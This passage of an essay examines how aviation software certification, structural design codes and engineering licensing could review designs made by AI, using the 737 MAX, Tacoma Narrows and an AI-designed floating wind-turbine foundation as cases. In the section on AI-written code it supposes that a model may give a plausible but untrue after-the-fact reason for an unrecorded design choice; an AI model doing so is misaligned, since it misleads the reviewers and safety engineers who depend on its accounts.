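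The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation, which assumes an airplane type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, it has 100 such failures in total. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each must happen less than about once in a billion hours. Modern fleets are far larger, but regulators have kept the figure as an aid to judgment.

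The target is a rate of failure, whereas the objectives are all about whether the software is correct. It isn't obvious why a developer who produces more evidence of correctness should end up with software that fails less often. Rushby favors an answer that other researchers had proposed, which is to treat the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it is in use. Leaving out some technicalities:

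P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use testing to limit the chance that imperfect software fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the chance of imperfection has to be tiny. Rushby doubts that it is. From recorded incidents, he guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or worse. If whole-system testing already keeps the chance that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand, the work done for Level A may leave a chance of imperfection of around one in 10,000, which is still impressive but far from one in a billion.

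### Requirements, code and unexplained code

The requirements come in layers. A high-level requirement describes what the software should do as seen from outside. George Romanski, who runs a company that verifies avionics software, says in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that these requirements need not reflect the software's internal structure. For the spoilers, one might be "raise the spoilers when the pilot has armed them and the airplane is on the ground." A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to work from. It would have to define "on the ground," for example as both main landing-gear legs being compressed or the wheels spinning above a set speed.

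Traceability means that engineers can follow documented links in both directions between each system requirement and the code and tests, through all of these layers. The links let them check that no requirement has been forgotten and that every piece of code has a reason to be there. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a certification finding, a formal defect, even if the code works correctly. The developer must remove the code or write a requirement that justifies it. Avionics certification is much stricter about mechanism than drug approval, which allows a company to sell a molecule whose effect nobody can explain.

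Designers inevitably make choices that no higher-level requirement specifies. A landing-gear switch may flicker at touchdown, so a designer might have the software accept a reading only after it occurs three times in a row. The guidance calls this a derived requirement. Because nobody considered it in the original hazard assessment, the designer has to send it to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole airplane, who check how the added delay would affect a landing on a short runway.

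### Four tests out of eight

Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise (structural coverage). At Level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The spoiler decision has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that both legs are compressed, and C that the wheels are spinning. Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

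| Test | A: armed | B: both legs compressed | C: wheels spinning | Raise spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 2, only B between tests 1 and 3, and only C between tests 3 and 4, and the result changes each time. A weaker criterion would require only that the decision be true in one test and false in another, which tests 1 and 2 satisfy. Code that omitted the wheel-speed condition would pass both of those tests but fail test 4. The number of tests avoided grows with the number of conditions, since a decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but can need as few as 11 tests.

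Besides making testing thorough, MC/DC in practice requires somebody to write down the program's logic in detail before anyone can test it adequately. Rushby explains that the tests come from the requirements but coverage is measured on the code, so testers can reach full coverage only if the requirements branch in essentially the same way as the code. The measurement also exposes extra code. If a programmer had added a fourth way to raise the spoilers, no requirements-based test would target it, and the coverage report would probably show the gap.

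None of this helps if the requirement is wrong. All four tests in the table would have passed on the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed in Warsaw on September 14, 1993, which had spoiler logic much like this. It landed on a wet runway with a stronger tailwind than its crew expected. The right wheels touched first and slid on the water without spinning up. The spoilers rose only after the left leg came down about nine seconds later. The airplane ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions but also cited design features that had limited the braking.

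### Who does the understanding

The official who signs the approval doesn't read all the code. In the United States, the FAA delegates most of the detailed oversight to designated engineering representatives, who are FAA-approved engineers usually employed by the manufacturer or an outside firm. *Verification of safety-critical software* (Andersen and Romanski, 2011) describes four review meetings these representatives hold with the developer. They review the plans first, then the requirements and code when about half are ready, then the testing when it is half done, and finally the complete evidence. The FAA gives the final approval.

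Company employees who judge their own company's work have a conflict of interest. Rushby reports the usual defense, which is that insiders know the system better than any outsider could and that the FAA could never hire enough people to replace them. He was more worried about outsourcing, which had moved software work to companies without a safety tradition, with outside consultants overseeing it.

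Within each project, many reviews at the higher levels also require independence, which means that someone other than the author of a requirement or piece of code must verify it. Andersen and Romanski's company, Verocel, makes one named engineer responsible for each review, because sharing responsibility among a group may leave nobody feeling responsible.

Engineers don't fully trust their tools either. A compiler could introduce an error when it turns the source code that people write into the machine code that runs on the airplane, so testers test the compiled program. At Level A, they must also separately verify any machine code the compiler adds that does not correspond to anything in the source.

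A developer who wants to skip such checks can have a tool qualified under DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C. Qualifying a tool that produces flight code takes about as much work as certifying flight software. Tools that only look for errors face lighter requirements, but these are stricter if the developer wants to use the tool to justify dropping some other check.

Finding problems in software can depend largely on people paying attention. Verocel supplied records from 13 projects for a study that the FAA commissioned. The projects totaled 250,000 effective lines of code, a count that excludes blank lines, comments and the like. Andersen and Romanski report that engineers using their own judgment found 77% of the problems: 54% through manual analysis, 15% in reviews and 8% by noticing something while working on something else. Tests and coverage measurements accounted for the remaining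 23%.

The 8% figure has some weaknesses. All the data came from one company, which sells this kind of work. "Analysis" here meant inspecting software by hand to reconstruct its missing documents, which gives engineers unusually long with the code. The problems also ranged from coding errors to faulty comments, and later tests might have found some of them anyway. Even so, the figure seems important for AI-made designs. The engineers found these problems without looking for them, and recognized them only because they knew roughly what the software was supposed to do.

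### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

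On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS soon after takeoff. The crew pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control. On March 10, 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that crew lost control too. The two crashes killed 346 people.

When a sensor reading indicated that the 737 MAX's nose was too high, the MCAS software pushed it down as Boeing had specified, and investigators did not find that the software had departed from its requirements. The mistakes were in the hazard assessment. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. With a catastrophic rating, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

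The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would have done, but without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also triggered a shaking control column and false airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to sort out several problems at once. The following month, an international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents it sent to the FAA. Many people understood parts of MCAS, but the approval process had not ensured that anyone combined that knowledge to work out how a false sensor reading would affect the crew.

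The accidents complicate a common claim by supporters of this regime, that no crash has been attributed to software error. Rushby wrote in 2011 that this was true of passenger service, although he noted one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software played a part. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) still states that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. After the 737 MAX, this is true only if "failure" means that a program departed from its requirements. MCAS met its requirements, but it was far from perfect in Rushby's sense, where the standard is what the requirements should have said.

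Even in its narrow form, the record is remarkable, and it suggests that the guidance works very well against programming errors. The guidance may not deserve all the credit, since the industry also investigates accidents thoroughly and changes its designs slowly. Rushby had already concluded from incident reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. So the most common gap has been in understanding the software's purpose and hazards, even though certification requires its mechanism to be documented down to individual branches.

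### Components that learn from data

A neural network learns its behavior from examples, so the chain from requirement to code cannot be followed. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that nobody can link one of the network's numerical weights to a requirement. Structural coverage also stops being informative, because every input exercises all of the neurons to some degree and a single test can achieve 100% coverage. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for such components, describes conventional avionics as designed "by humans for humans" and says that people cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model.

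The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance, which replaces tracing code to requirements. The developer documents where the training data came from, shows that the data cover the component's operating conditions, and records the training process so that an auditor can tell how a particular version of the model was produced. The developer must give a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data and show that the model is stable under small disturbances in the input. EASA also asks for explanations of the model's behavior. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk where the model's internal logic can't be fully understood.

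This largely replaces understanding how a component works with understanding its provenance and carry-over. Regulators have so far accepted this only where the stakes are limited. EASA's initial policy excludes learned components at Levels A and B, and any that did not learn offline from labeled examples. The first edition of the committee's standard is similarly limited to models up to Level C that stop learning before they enter service. A learned component could not run the ground spoilers under either document.

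The FAA has started from individual projects. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function because the pilot can ignore the suggestion, and they agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA objects to the draft standard because it concentrates more on the development process than on evaluating the finished model. The FAA would like applicants to measure properties of the model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The objection seems reasonable, because a well-documented process can still produce a bad model.

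As of early December 2026, the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unpublished. In mid-2025 EUROCAE, the European standards body, was aiming to publish it at the end of that year. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, a committee presentation gave a new target of June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

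EASA's rules are also incomplete. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal, whose comment period closed in March, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA's framework gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operating conditions into requirements for the data and the network.

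In one special case, an opaque component can meet a stricter test. A new generation of collision-avoidance systems looks up the best maneuver for each combination of positions and speeds in a table that is too big for the memory of current avionics computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained neural networks to reproduce two simplified, open-source versions of this table. They checked each network against every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a smaller backup table, which the system checks first. The best networks were right at least 97% of the time, and with the backup table the system matched every entry. It took up less than a tenth of the space of the table it reproduced for vertical maneuvers, and just over a thousandth for horizontal ones.

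A certifier could accept that system without knowing how the network works, because the original table is a complete specification and the researchers checked all of it. But the check covers only the points in the table, not the values between them, and the tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger. Someone also has to decide whether the table gives good advice. Very few functions come with a specification this complete. To write a table of correct answers for MCAS, someone would first have to decide what should happen when a sensor is wrong.

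### Ordinary code written by an AI

An AI that writes conventional source code doesn't raise the same difficulty, because an engineer can read the code and trace it to requirements. DO-178C sets objectives for the software and its evidence but lets the developer choose how to write the software. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Developers already treat compilers similarly.

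So a company could probably use a language model to write Level A code today if it carried out every review and test the guidance requires. It could hardly qualify the model to skip those checks, because a tool that generates flight code needs the same kind of requirements and traceability as flight software, and a large neural network cannot provide them. Zietsman adds that under DO-330 a change to a qualified tool means qualifying it again, at least in part, and commercial language models change every few months. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, conclude that language models can help substantially in safety-critical engineering but pose a significant risk without safeguards, partly because engineers may rely on them too much.

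Decisions that an AI makes without recording them are the harder problem. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write the wheel-speed check for the spoilers, and the model averages the last ten readings to smooth out noise. Averaging is sensible, but on a slippery runway the average would lag behind the true speed and delay the spoilers. A human programmer should record the choice as a derived requirement, so that the safety engineers can consider the delay, and can usually explain the choice if a reviewer asks. A model may leave no record, and if asked later, it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice.

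Structural coverage wouldn't reveal the averaging, because it adds no new branch to the decision. Tests that feed in a steady wheel speed would pass. A reviewer would have to notice and question the extra arithmetic, and know enough about landings to see the danger. An AI can also write code much faster than people can review it, which leaves less time to examine each calculation. If the same AI writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

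A company might try to solve the documentation problem by having an AI write requirements for existing code. DO-178B allows this kind of reverse engineering when documents are missing or inadequate, and 68% of the people surveyed for the FAA's study had used some form of it on a project. The FAA commissioned the study because it worried that the resulting requirements might only restate what the code does, without anyone working out what it should do. At Verocel, people did the reconstruction by hand and found more than half of the recorded problems that way. An AI could produce the same documents in minutes, with a requirement for every branch and a passing test for every requirement, without anyone having thought about them.

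For MCAS, this procedure would have produced a requirement that the function respond to a single sensor. The code would have met it and the links would have been complete, but the airplane would have been just as dangerous. An approver can guard against this by insisting that people write the high-level requirements from the hazard assessment before they see the code. This takes time, but it keeps the requirements independent of the code, so the code can fail to meet them.

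That precaution would not be enough for a superhuman program. An AI might write spoiler software that stops airplanes in a shorter distance than any human design, using ordinary code and thousands of low-level requirements that are each clear. Reviewers could confirm that every line of code matches its requirement. They would also have to confirm that the low-level requirements together achieve the high-level ones, which they couldn't do if no expert could follow how the program works. Labeling the unexplained requirements as derived would only send them to the safety engineers, who would have to judge how each one affects the airplane.

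## How can a structural code approve a structure unlike any built before?

Most bridges and large buildings are one-offs, so engineers can't test several hundred copies before people use the real one. They rely on the margins of strength over load set in a code, which code writers based largely on structures that had already stood for decades. This works well for another structure of the same type, but it is much less clear how much safety the same margin provides for a new type.

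### A beam that passes

A steel beam spans 8 meters and holds up part of an office floor. The floor and the beam weigh 12.5 kilonewtons per meter of beam (about 1.3 tonnes), and the engineer must allow another 10 kilonewtons per meter for people and furniture. A uniform load w on a span L bends the beam most in the middle, with a moment of wL²/8, so the two loads produce moments of 100 and 80 kilonewton-meters (kNm).

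The engineer doesn't simply compare the beam's strength with the total of 180. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the standard that underlies Europe's other structural codes, uses partial factors, which are multipliers that raise the assumed loads or lower the assumed strength. The usual factor is 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, since crowds are harder to predict than concrete:

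1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 80 = 255 kNm

The beam passes if its strength is at least 255 kNm. The strength is also a cautious figure, normally a value that about 95% of such beams would exceed, divided by a material factor of 1.0 for steel in bending and 1.5 for concrete.

Collapse is one limit state, a condition beyond which the structure no longer works as intended. The engineer repeats the comparison for others, such as sagging far enough to crack the partitions. These checks usually omit the extra factors because the consequences are milder. The method covers only the limit states somebody has thought to check.

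### The reliability index

To judge how much safety a set of factors provides, code writers use the reliability index, written as beta (β). It is the margin between average strength and average load, measured in standard deviations:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose beams with a stated strength of 255 kNm average 300 kNm, with a standard deviation of 27. Suppose also that the moment from the permanent load averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the moment from the heaviest load of people and furniture in 50 years averages 65, with a standard deviation of 20. The total moment then averages 165, and its variance is 10² + 20², or 500.

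β = (300 − 165) / √(27² + 500) = 135 / 35.1 ≈ 3.85

If strength and load are normally distributed, this beam has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing in 50 years. The Eurocode's usual target is a reliability index of 3.8, which corresponds to about a 1 in 14,000 chance.

The result depends heavily on how much the strength varies. If the standard deviation of the strength were 54 instead of 27, the average strength would be the same, but β would fall to 2.3 and the chance of failure would rise to about 1 in 100. An engineer working with an unfamiliar material may know its average strength from a few tests but have very little idea how much that strength varies.

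As in aviation, the required evidence depends on how bad a failure would be. BSI recommends these minimum values for structural members, with matching levels of checking:

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Minimum β over 50 years | Implied chance of failure | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm storage | 3.3 | 1 in 2,000 | The designer |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | Someone else in the same organization |
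| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 | A separate organization |

For the most serious class, BSI normally prefers measures such as stricter checking to larger load factors.

### Margins inherited from structures that stood

For most of the Eurocode's partial factors, the committees relied mainly on what BSI calls "a long experience of building tradition." In principle, a committee could instead choose a target for β, collect statistics on loads and materials, and derive the factors from them.

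Suppose an older code required beams like this one to be 1.42 times as strong as the total load, and those beams had stood for decades. Factors of 1.35 and 1.5 give the same beam, so a committee could adopt them without knowing the statistics, and someone could calculate β afterwards. Researchers have known how to calibrate codes directly to a reliability target since the 1970s, but Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, reports that Eurocode committees for particular materials still don't generally do it, probably because it seems too complex. A second generation of Eurocodes is now replacing the first, although BSI still lists the 2002 edition as the applicable UK standard during the transition. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, say the target reliability for the new generation is still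 under discussion.

The survival of structures for 50 years is good evidence because they have been through real storms, crowds and workmanship, including effects that no engineer calculated. But their survival doesn't show which features kept them up. Partition walls and cladding, for example, often stiffen a building even though the designer ignored them. An AI that removed all the material the code calculation didn't require could remove some of this hidden reserve and still meet the code.

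The evidence also covers only structures reasonably like earlier ones. Köhler's lecture notes, *Calibration* (2020), describe design standards as simple rules that reflect current best practice and generally apply to regular structures. Committees do extend the standards, but slowly. Additions in the second generation of the Eurocodes include glass, fiber-reinforced polymers and membrane structures, according to *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues.

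### Safety without knowing the stresses

Engineers usually don't know the forces inside a finished structure, even an ordinary one. Jacques Heyman, an engineer and historian of engineering, explained why with a four-legged stool. If someone who weighs 80 kilograms sits in the middle, each leg should carry 20. But on a slightly uneven floor, one leg doesn't touch the ground, the leg diagonally opposite carries almost nothing, and the other two carry about 40 each. A gap of a fraction of a millimeter can cause this, so nobody can calculate the real forces without a very precise survey of the floor. Buildings have the same problem, because foundations settle and parts never fit perfectly.

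According to the safe theorem of plastic design, first proved in the 1930s, an engineer doesn't need to know the real forces inside a structure to show that it can carry its loads. Under certain conditions, the structure will not collapse if the engineer can find any set of internal forces that balances those loads and nowhere exceeds the structure's strength.

Suppose each leg of the stool starts to squash at 25 kilograms. Forces of 20 kilograms in each leg would balance the sitter's weight without exceeding that strength, so the theorem guarantees that the stool is safe. On the uneven floor, the two overloaded legs squash a little until the other two touch the ground and share the load.

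The office beam works similarly if the builder fixes both ends firmly into walls. The moment at the ends and the moment in the middle must then add up to 255 kNm. The standard elastic calculation gives 170 kNm at the ends and 85 kNm in the middle, but both figures change if a wall gives way slightly. The theorem lets the engineer assume 127.5 kNm in both places and choose a beam half as strong as the original.

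The material has to be ductile, meaning that it can stretch or squash a good deal without losing strength. If the stool had glass legs, the two overloaded ones would shatter before the others could take more of the load. The parts must also not buckle, because a slender leg that bows sideways loses strength while it still needs to carry its share of the load.

Neither drug approval nor avionics certification has an equivalent of this theorem. An AI could submit an intricate steel frame along with a list of the force in every member. A reviewer could confirm that the forces balance at each joint and that no member carries more than its strength, without knowing why the AI chose that arrangement. But a program that minimizes weight tends to produce slender members, where buckling matters most and the theorem is least reliable. The theorem also covers only the steady loads included in the analysis,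 so it gives no protection against fatigue, vibration or an overlooked load.

### Bridges that outgrew the theory

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Clark Eldridge's first design had stiffening trusses 25 feet deep and would have cost $11 million. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer of the time, replaced the trusses with girders 8 feet deep, which cut the cost to $8 million. According to the American Physical Society, Moisseiff and a colleague argued that the wind would push the deck only sideways.

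In fact the deck also moved up and down, and on the last morning it began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the deck, which twisted it further until the bridge tore apart. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, states that Moisseiff's design fully met the requirements of accepted theory. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* quotes the official investigators, who similarly found the bridge "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that engineers usually considered.

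A competent reviewer in 1939 would therefore probably have approved the bridge. Larger partial factors might have made it heavier and stiffer, but they would have made it stiff enough only by luck. A partial factor multiplies a load that is already in the calculation, and the calculation did not include the forces that destroyed this bridge.

Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a review of nineteenth-century suspension bridges that the wind had damaged, and concluded that the profession had forgotten them. WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied Eldridge's more conventional design believe the bridge would still be standing if it had been built to that design. The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests for bridges built with federal money.

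London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, had a milder version of the same problem. When it opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways so much that its owners closed it two days later. People walking on a moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further in the direction it is already going. Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, found in tests that about 160 people could walk on one span with little movement, but a few more made the sway grow rapidly. Design codes at the time dealt mainly with the vertical force of footsteps. Arup also found reports of similar swaying on older bridges, but the codes had not incorporated them. Arup fitted dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

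Sibly and Walker argued in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977) that such failures follow a pattern. They studied the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907) and Tacoma Narrows, and linked them to the box-girder bridges that failed around 1970. In each case, engineers began with a type of bridge that worked well and gradually made it longer or lighter. Eventually an effect too small to matter in the early bridges caused a collapse. By then, designers had inherited the method without clearly knowing where it stopped being valid.

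The failures are about 30 years apart, roughly one professional generation, but five cases are too few to establish a cycle. The explanation is more convincing than the timing. It also raises a concern about AI-made designs, because an optimizer can go from a familiar structure to the extreme end of its type in one afternoon, without anyone building the intermediate bridges whose odd behavior might have served as a warning.

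### Mistakes that β leaves out

Most structures that fail do so for ordinary reasons. In the 1970s, Matousek and Schneider examined about 800 cases of damage and failure and traced most of the harm to human error. They thought better checking could have caught much of this error. BSI acknowledges that the true frequency of failure depends significantly on human error and that partial factors don't account for it. It calls the calculated probabilities "only notional values," useful for comparing structures.

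In 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from the roof on the same long rods. In a later version, the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, an increase too large for a factor of 1.35 or 1.5 to cover. The engineers approved the change without calculating its effect on the load.

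An AI might make fewer arithmetic mistakes than people do, but β wouldn't reflect that improvement or any new kinds of error the AI introduced.

### Routes for an unusual structure

BSI notes that the Eurocodes don't specifically cover unusual forms of construction, and that designers of such structures will need "additional expert consideration." Engineers can get a novel structure approved in several ways.

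Under the Eurocode, designers can use a different design rule if they show that it respects the code's basic principles and is at least as safe as the standard one, but they then can't claim that the design fully follows the code. American building codes have a similar clause, which lets a local official accept an alternative material or method that is equivalent to what the code prescribes. In both cases somebody has to judge equivalence, which is hard for a structure with no close precedent.

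Performance-based design replaces the detailed rules with a target, such as not collapsing in a very rare earthquake. Developers in San Francisco and Los Angeles have used it for towers taller than the ordinary rules allow for their structural system. The engineers simulate the building in strong earthquakes, typically 11 or more, and measure how far it sways and how badly its parts yield. Independent reviewers, usually including a structural engineer and an expert on ground motion, start questioning the assumptions early in the project. They have to judge whether the simulation includes the ways the building could fail, but they don't have to repeat the design. Reviewers of Moisseiff's bridge, for example, would have needed to ask whether the analysis included twisting.

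Engineers can also test parts of a structure and derive a design strength from the results. The Eurocode's annex on testing penalizes small samples. Suppose a new type of joint fails at 100 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 10. After three tests, the engineer may assume a strength of only 66 kilonewtons, before applying the usual partial factor. After ten tests, the figure rises to 81. But if earlier experience has established how much such joints vary, three tests are enough to reach 81. For an unfamiliar joint, the engineer therefore needs about seven more tests to reach the same strength.

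Finally, engineers can proof load the finished structure, which means loading it slightly beyond what it should carry in use. This is most informative for structures that nobody understands well. Suppose the office beam holds under a test moment of 200 kNm. For the ordinary beam, this barely changes the estimated chance of failure, because almost all such beams would pass. For the beam with twice the scatter, it cuts the chance of failure over 50 years from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, because it rules out the weakest beams. Proof loading doesn't help with corrosion or fatigue, however, and engineers can't time the test to coincide with a once-in-50-years storm.

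All of these routes can accept an AI-designed structure. They work best when somebody can say how the structure might fail, since that determines what to simulate, which parts to test and where to apply the load.

### A floating foundation designed by AI

The clearest case so far of an AI-made structure going through outside review is a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zhejiang University system that produced it. A language model chooses which engineering program to run next, while conventional software does the physics calculations.

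The system first turns a written brief into a specification. It takes the general layout from a published reference platform, then repeatedly removes material where stresses are low and adds it where they are high. It scales the resulting shape up to the target power. The platform's depth in the water stays fixed while its horizontal dimensions grow, initially with the square root of the power, so a turbine four times as powerful would need a platform about twice as wide.

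Another optimizer then chooses the diameters and wall thicknesses that minimize weight. It has to keep the average tilt in operation within 5 degrees, keep the load on every part within that part's strength, avoid frequencies at which the turning rotor would shake the tower, and limit fatigue over a 25-year life. Another program simulates wind, waves, structure and turbine controls together. If a program crashes or the design breaks a limit, the system picks from a fixed set of remedies, such as a finer mesh or different dimensions, and tries again.

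Yu and colleagues compared the result with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt demonstration project that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI's design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt instead of 278, and would cost 18,197 yuan per kilowatt instead of 19,800. Both figures are 8.1% lower, which would save about 450 tonnes of steel and 32 million yuan for the whole unit. In simulations of extreme seas, the AI design's motions were similar to TuQiang's or smaller.

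The comparison is not fully independent, because TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, and representatives of the project's owner supplied the site data. The AI therefore worked on a problem that people close to the project had already solved. The savings also come from comparing calculated designs, and an early-stage design often gains weight when engineers work out the details.

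#### The automated reviewer

The system used an Automated Reviewer to decide when a candidate was good enough. The reviewer scores each candidate from 0 to 100 on five measures and combines the scores. Steel use counts for 30%, cost for 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life for 15% each. A candidate needs at least 85 overall and at least 60 on every measure. The developers set the scoring scales using 11 real floating wind projects.

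The paper argues that the score predicts whether a regulator would approve a design, but the evidence is thin. Over half of the score measures steel and cost, which matter more to a buyer than to a safety reviewer. The earlier simulations account for strength and stability instead. The threshold of 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those projects would fall short of it. This suggests that the score mainly measures how competitive a design is.

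The developers also scored the reference projects against published offshore rules, and these scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the first set. With only 11 projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The developers did this second scoring themselves, and real projects give little information about designs a regulator would reject.

#### What the classification society approved

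The team sent its top candidate, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society, which sets and checks standards for ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the reasons for the design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings, extreme conditions and the paths that loads take through the structure. The system had logged every step, so the team could trace a questioned number to the computation that produced it. The team responded with further analyses and some changes to the design, and the society then granted Approval in Principle.

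That approval means the concept appears feasible and meets the relevant rules at an early stage. It doesn't permit anyone to build or install the foundation. The project still needs a detailed design, fabrication plans, inspection during construction and final certification, and Yu and colleagues leave detailed design and construction entirely to people. The system doesn't produce welding plans or inspection schedules. Its simulations can't fully capture breaking waves and slamming, which need wave-tank tests or very intensive computation, and the developers accept that any claim about surviving typhoons requires a full-scale prototype.

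The certificate is described as "gold-standard" proof that the reviewer's threshold works, but it records one pass in one attempt, which is statistically compatible with a true pass rate as low as 5%. Nobody tested whether the society would reject a low-scoring candidate, and the design that passed had changed since the reviewer scored it. Choosing the highest scorer from a large field also tends to favor designs that the score overrates. A useful test would be expensive, as would relying on a wrong threshold. It would involve sending the society perhaps 20 candidates with a wide range of scores, without revealing the scores.

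The case shows that an AI can assemble a design and supporting documents good enough for expert reviewers to work with. It is less informative about superhuman designs, because the foundation is a recognizable type of platform, and the society's experts could ask how the loads reach the moorings and understand the answer.

### The engineer's seal

If the foundation is ever built, Yu and colleagues want the human engineer who submits the design to remain accountable for it. The profession already works this way. In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the drawings and can lose the license over them, as two of the engineers responsible for the Kansas City walkways did.

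An engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge." *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes this as active involvement from conception to completion. The engineer, or people under the engineer's direction, must make the engineering decisions. Reviewing someone else's finished drawings is not enough.

The society's ethics board applied this to AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case it considered, an engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure, gave them a cursory review and sealed them. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board decided that using the tool was acceptable but sealing its output without responsible charge was unethical. It compared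 AI to an engineering intern, whose recommendations the engineer should challenge and understand before accepting.

Several professional bodies took positions on AI in 2025 and 2026, and they differ in how well an engineer must understand an AI tool's results. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is probably the strictest. Under guidelines it approved in July 2025, an engineer must fully understand the results and be able to reproduce them without AI.

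NCEES (2025), the national council of American licensing boards, adopted a more general statement the same year. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reprints it and notes that it isn't yet law in Idaho. Under the statement, engineers keep ultimate responsibility, check AI results independently, and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) advises engineers to approve only work that they "understand sufficiently" and can justify from established principles, evidence and standards, and says they can't delegate this responsibility to a tool.

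Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers recommends that a senior engineer review AI-made designs. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, it also asks whether a firm that lets an AI do the design still meets laws that reserve design for "competent persons." It suggests keeping such tools from the most junior engineers until they show that they understand the process themselves, because otherwise fewer senior engineers may be able to review designs later. American rules may still change. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), a notice for a web event, describes a working group that is gathering views on the risks of AI and gaps in current practice.

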